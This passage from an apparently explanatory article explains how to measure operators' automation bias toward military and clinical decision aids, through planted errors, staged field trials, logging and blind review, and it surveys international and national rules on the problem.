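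Running the test over several months would also let researchers keep the machine's error rate as low as 1 per cent. If 72 operators per group each classified 100 contacts a month during routine simulator training, and the machine mislabelled one in every 100, the test would reach the required 288 wrong recommendations per group in four months. However, one month's data would not be enough to show whether the redesign's benefit was fading. With 72 wrong recommendations per group, the chance of detecting the fall from 18.2 to 8.3 per cent is only about 43 per cent.

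### The person alone and the machine alone

Operators can be more accurate with a redesigned aid than with the standard one and still be less accurate than the aid alone. Testers can calculate the aid's own accuracy from the same trials by scoring its recommendations as if the operator had accepted all of them.

In the earlier example, the operators are right about 80 per cent of contacts and the machine is right about 90 per cent. If the operators never change an answer that the machine agrees with, the response rates in the earlier table imply that their final accuracy would be 94.7 per cent with the standard aid and 95.4 per cent with the redesigned one. An operator who always knew whether to believe their own answer or the machine's would reach 98 per cent. Both designs are therefore more accurate than the person alone or the machine alone, and the redesign closes about a fifth of the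 gap between the standard aid and 98 per cent.

That result depends on people and the machine making different mistakes, and on people knowing when to defer. In the mine-hunting experiment, people using the aid did no better than practised people without it or the aid alone.

How much an aid helps also depends on how reliable it is and how difficult the task is. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a highly reliable aid made people more accurate than they were without one, but a less reliable aid made no significant difference. The reliable aid helped only in the difficult version of the task. A test that uses mostly easy contacts might therefore show no difference between two displays, even if one is much better for difficult contacts.

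Keeping the operator can be the right choice even when the machine alone scores higher. When the alerts were correct, software that enforced its own warnings would have stopped every harmful drug, whereas students overrode some warnings and missed 8.3 per cent. But students caught 22 per cent of the harmful drugs that the software missed. A simulator contains only the machine failures its designers thought of, so it probably underestimates what people contribute when something unexpected happens.

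### Trials in real operations

Researchers running a field trial cannot plant false targets in a real war, so they have to learn from the errors that occur anyway. They will also have trouble keeping a control group, because commanders will seldom agree to leave half their units without an improvement for long.

Introducing a redesigned system in stages helps testers separate its effects from those of other changes. Suppose 12 targeting teams are due to receive the system. Three teams, chosen at random, switch in the first month, three more in the third, and so on until all have it. Each month until the last switch, the testers compare the teams that have the system with those still waiting. If the government loosens the rules for strikes halfway through, both groups work under the new rules, so testers are less likely to mistake the effect of the new rules for an effect of the software.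 Twelve teams is still a small sample, and staff who move between teams will carry habits from one system to the other.

The software should log the recommendation and its version, the operator's first answer if there was one, the evidence they opened, the time they took, the final decision and the reason for any override. The override rate alone is ambiguous, because if it falls after the redesign, the advice may have improved or operators may have stopped checking the advice.

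Reviewers need to find out which of the system's recommendations were right, including the ones that operators accepted. A unit that investigates only the recommendations its operators rejected will learn how often they rejected good advice, but nothing about the bad advice they followed. If 1 per cent of accepted recommendations are wrong, a random sample of 100 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no errors. Reviewers would have to examine about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

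Reviewers should judge each case without seeing the machine's label or the operator's decision, since they can have automation bias too. They also need newer or different evidence. A reviewer with only the old database entry for the school in Minab would have recorded the strike as correctly aimed.

Field data will still contain few confirmed errors, and the navy may never learn whether operators were right to reject a target. It would therefore continue the simulator sessions with planted errors after the system entered service. If operators started to follow more of the planted errors, the navy would have a warning before the same behavior killed people.

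### What official rules require

Governments have acknowledged automation bias in several texts, but none of those below specifies how to measure it or how much is acceptable. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes the declaration as saying that states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding, and that clause addresses the bias through training, not system design.

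A United Nations group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons came closer to a technical requirement in its May 2025 draft, which called on states to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Detecting the bias would require a test, but "as much as possible" doesn't set a standard that a system could fail.

The group's work has not become law. The 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) records only provisional agreement and leaves open what kind of instrument the text might become. According to a United Nations transcript, as the group was finishing its report in September 2026, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the agreed elements created no new legal obligations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November the conference that received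 the group's work did not agree to start negotiating a treaty, because the United States and Russia opposed it.

Even a treaty based on the December draft might not cover most of the systems discussed here. The draft describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Patriot's automatic mode might fit that description. A system that recommends a target for a person to approve would not, although automation bias matters most when a person is supposed to check the system's output.

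National rules cover testing in more detail. The US Department of Defense's 2023 Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. The British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, requires teams to test and assure AI throughout its life. But neither directive sets a maximum rate at which operators may follow wrong advice or reject correct advice.

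A single limit for every system would be hard to justify, because the harm from each error differs between a missile battery and a planning tool. A rule could instead require every supplier to report both error rates, the omission rate, and the scores of the operator alone and the machine alone. Suppliers would also have to report what share of the advice in the test was wrong and how long the operators had used the system. Otherwise, a supplier could get a low rate of commission errors by testing new users on an obviously unreliable machine.
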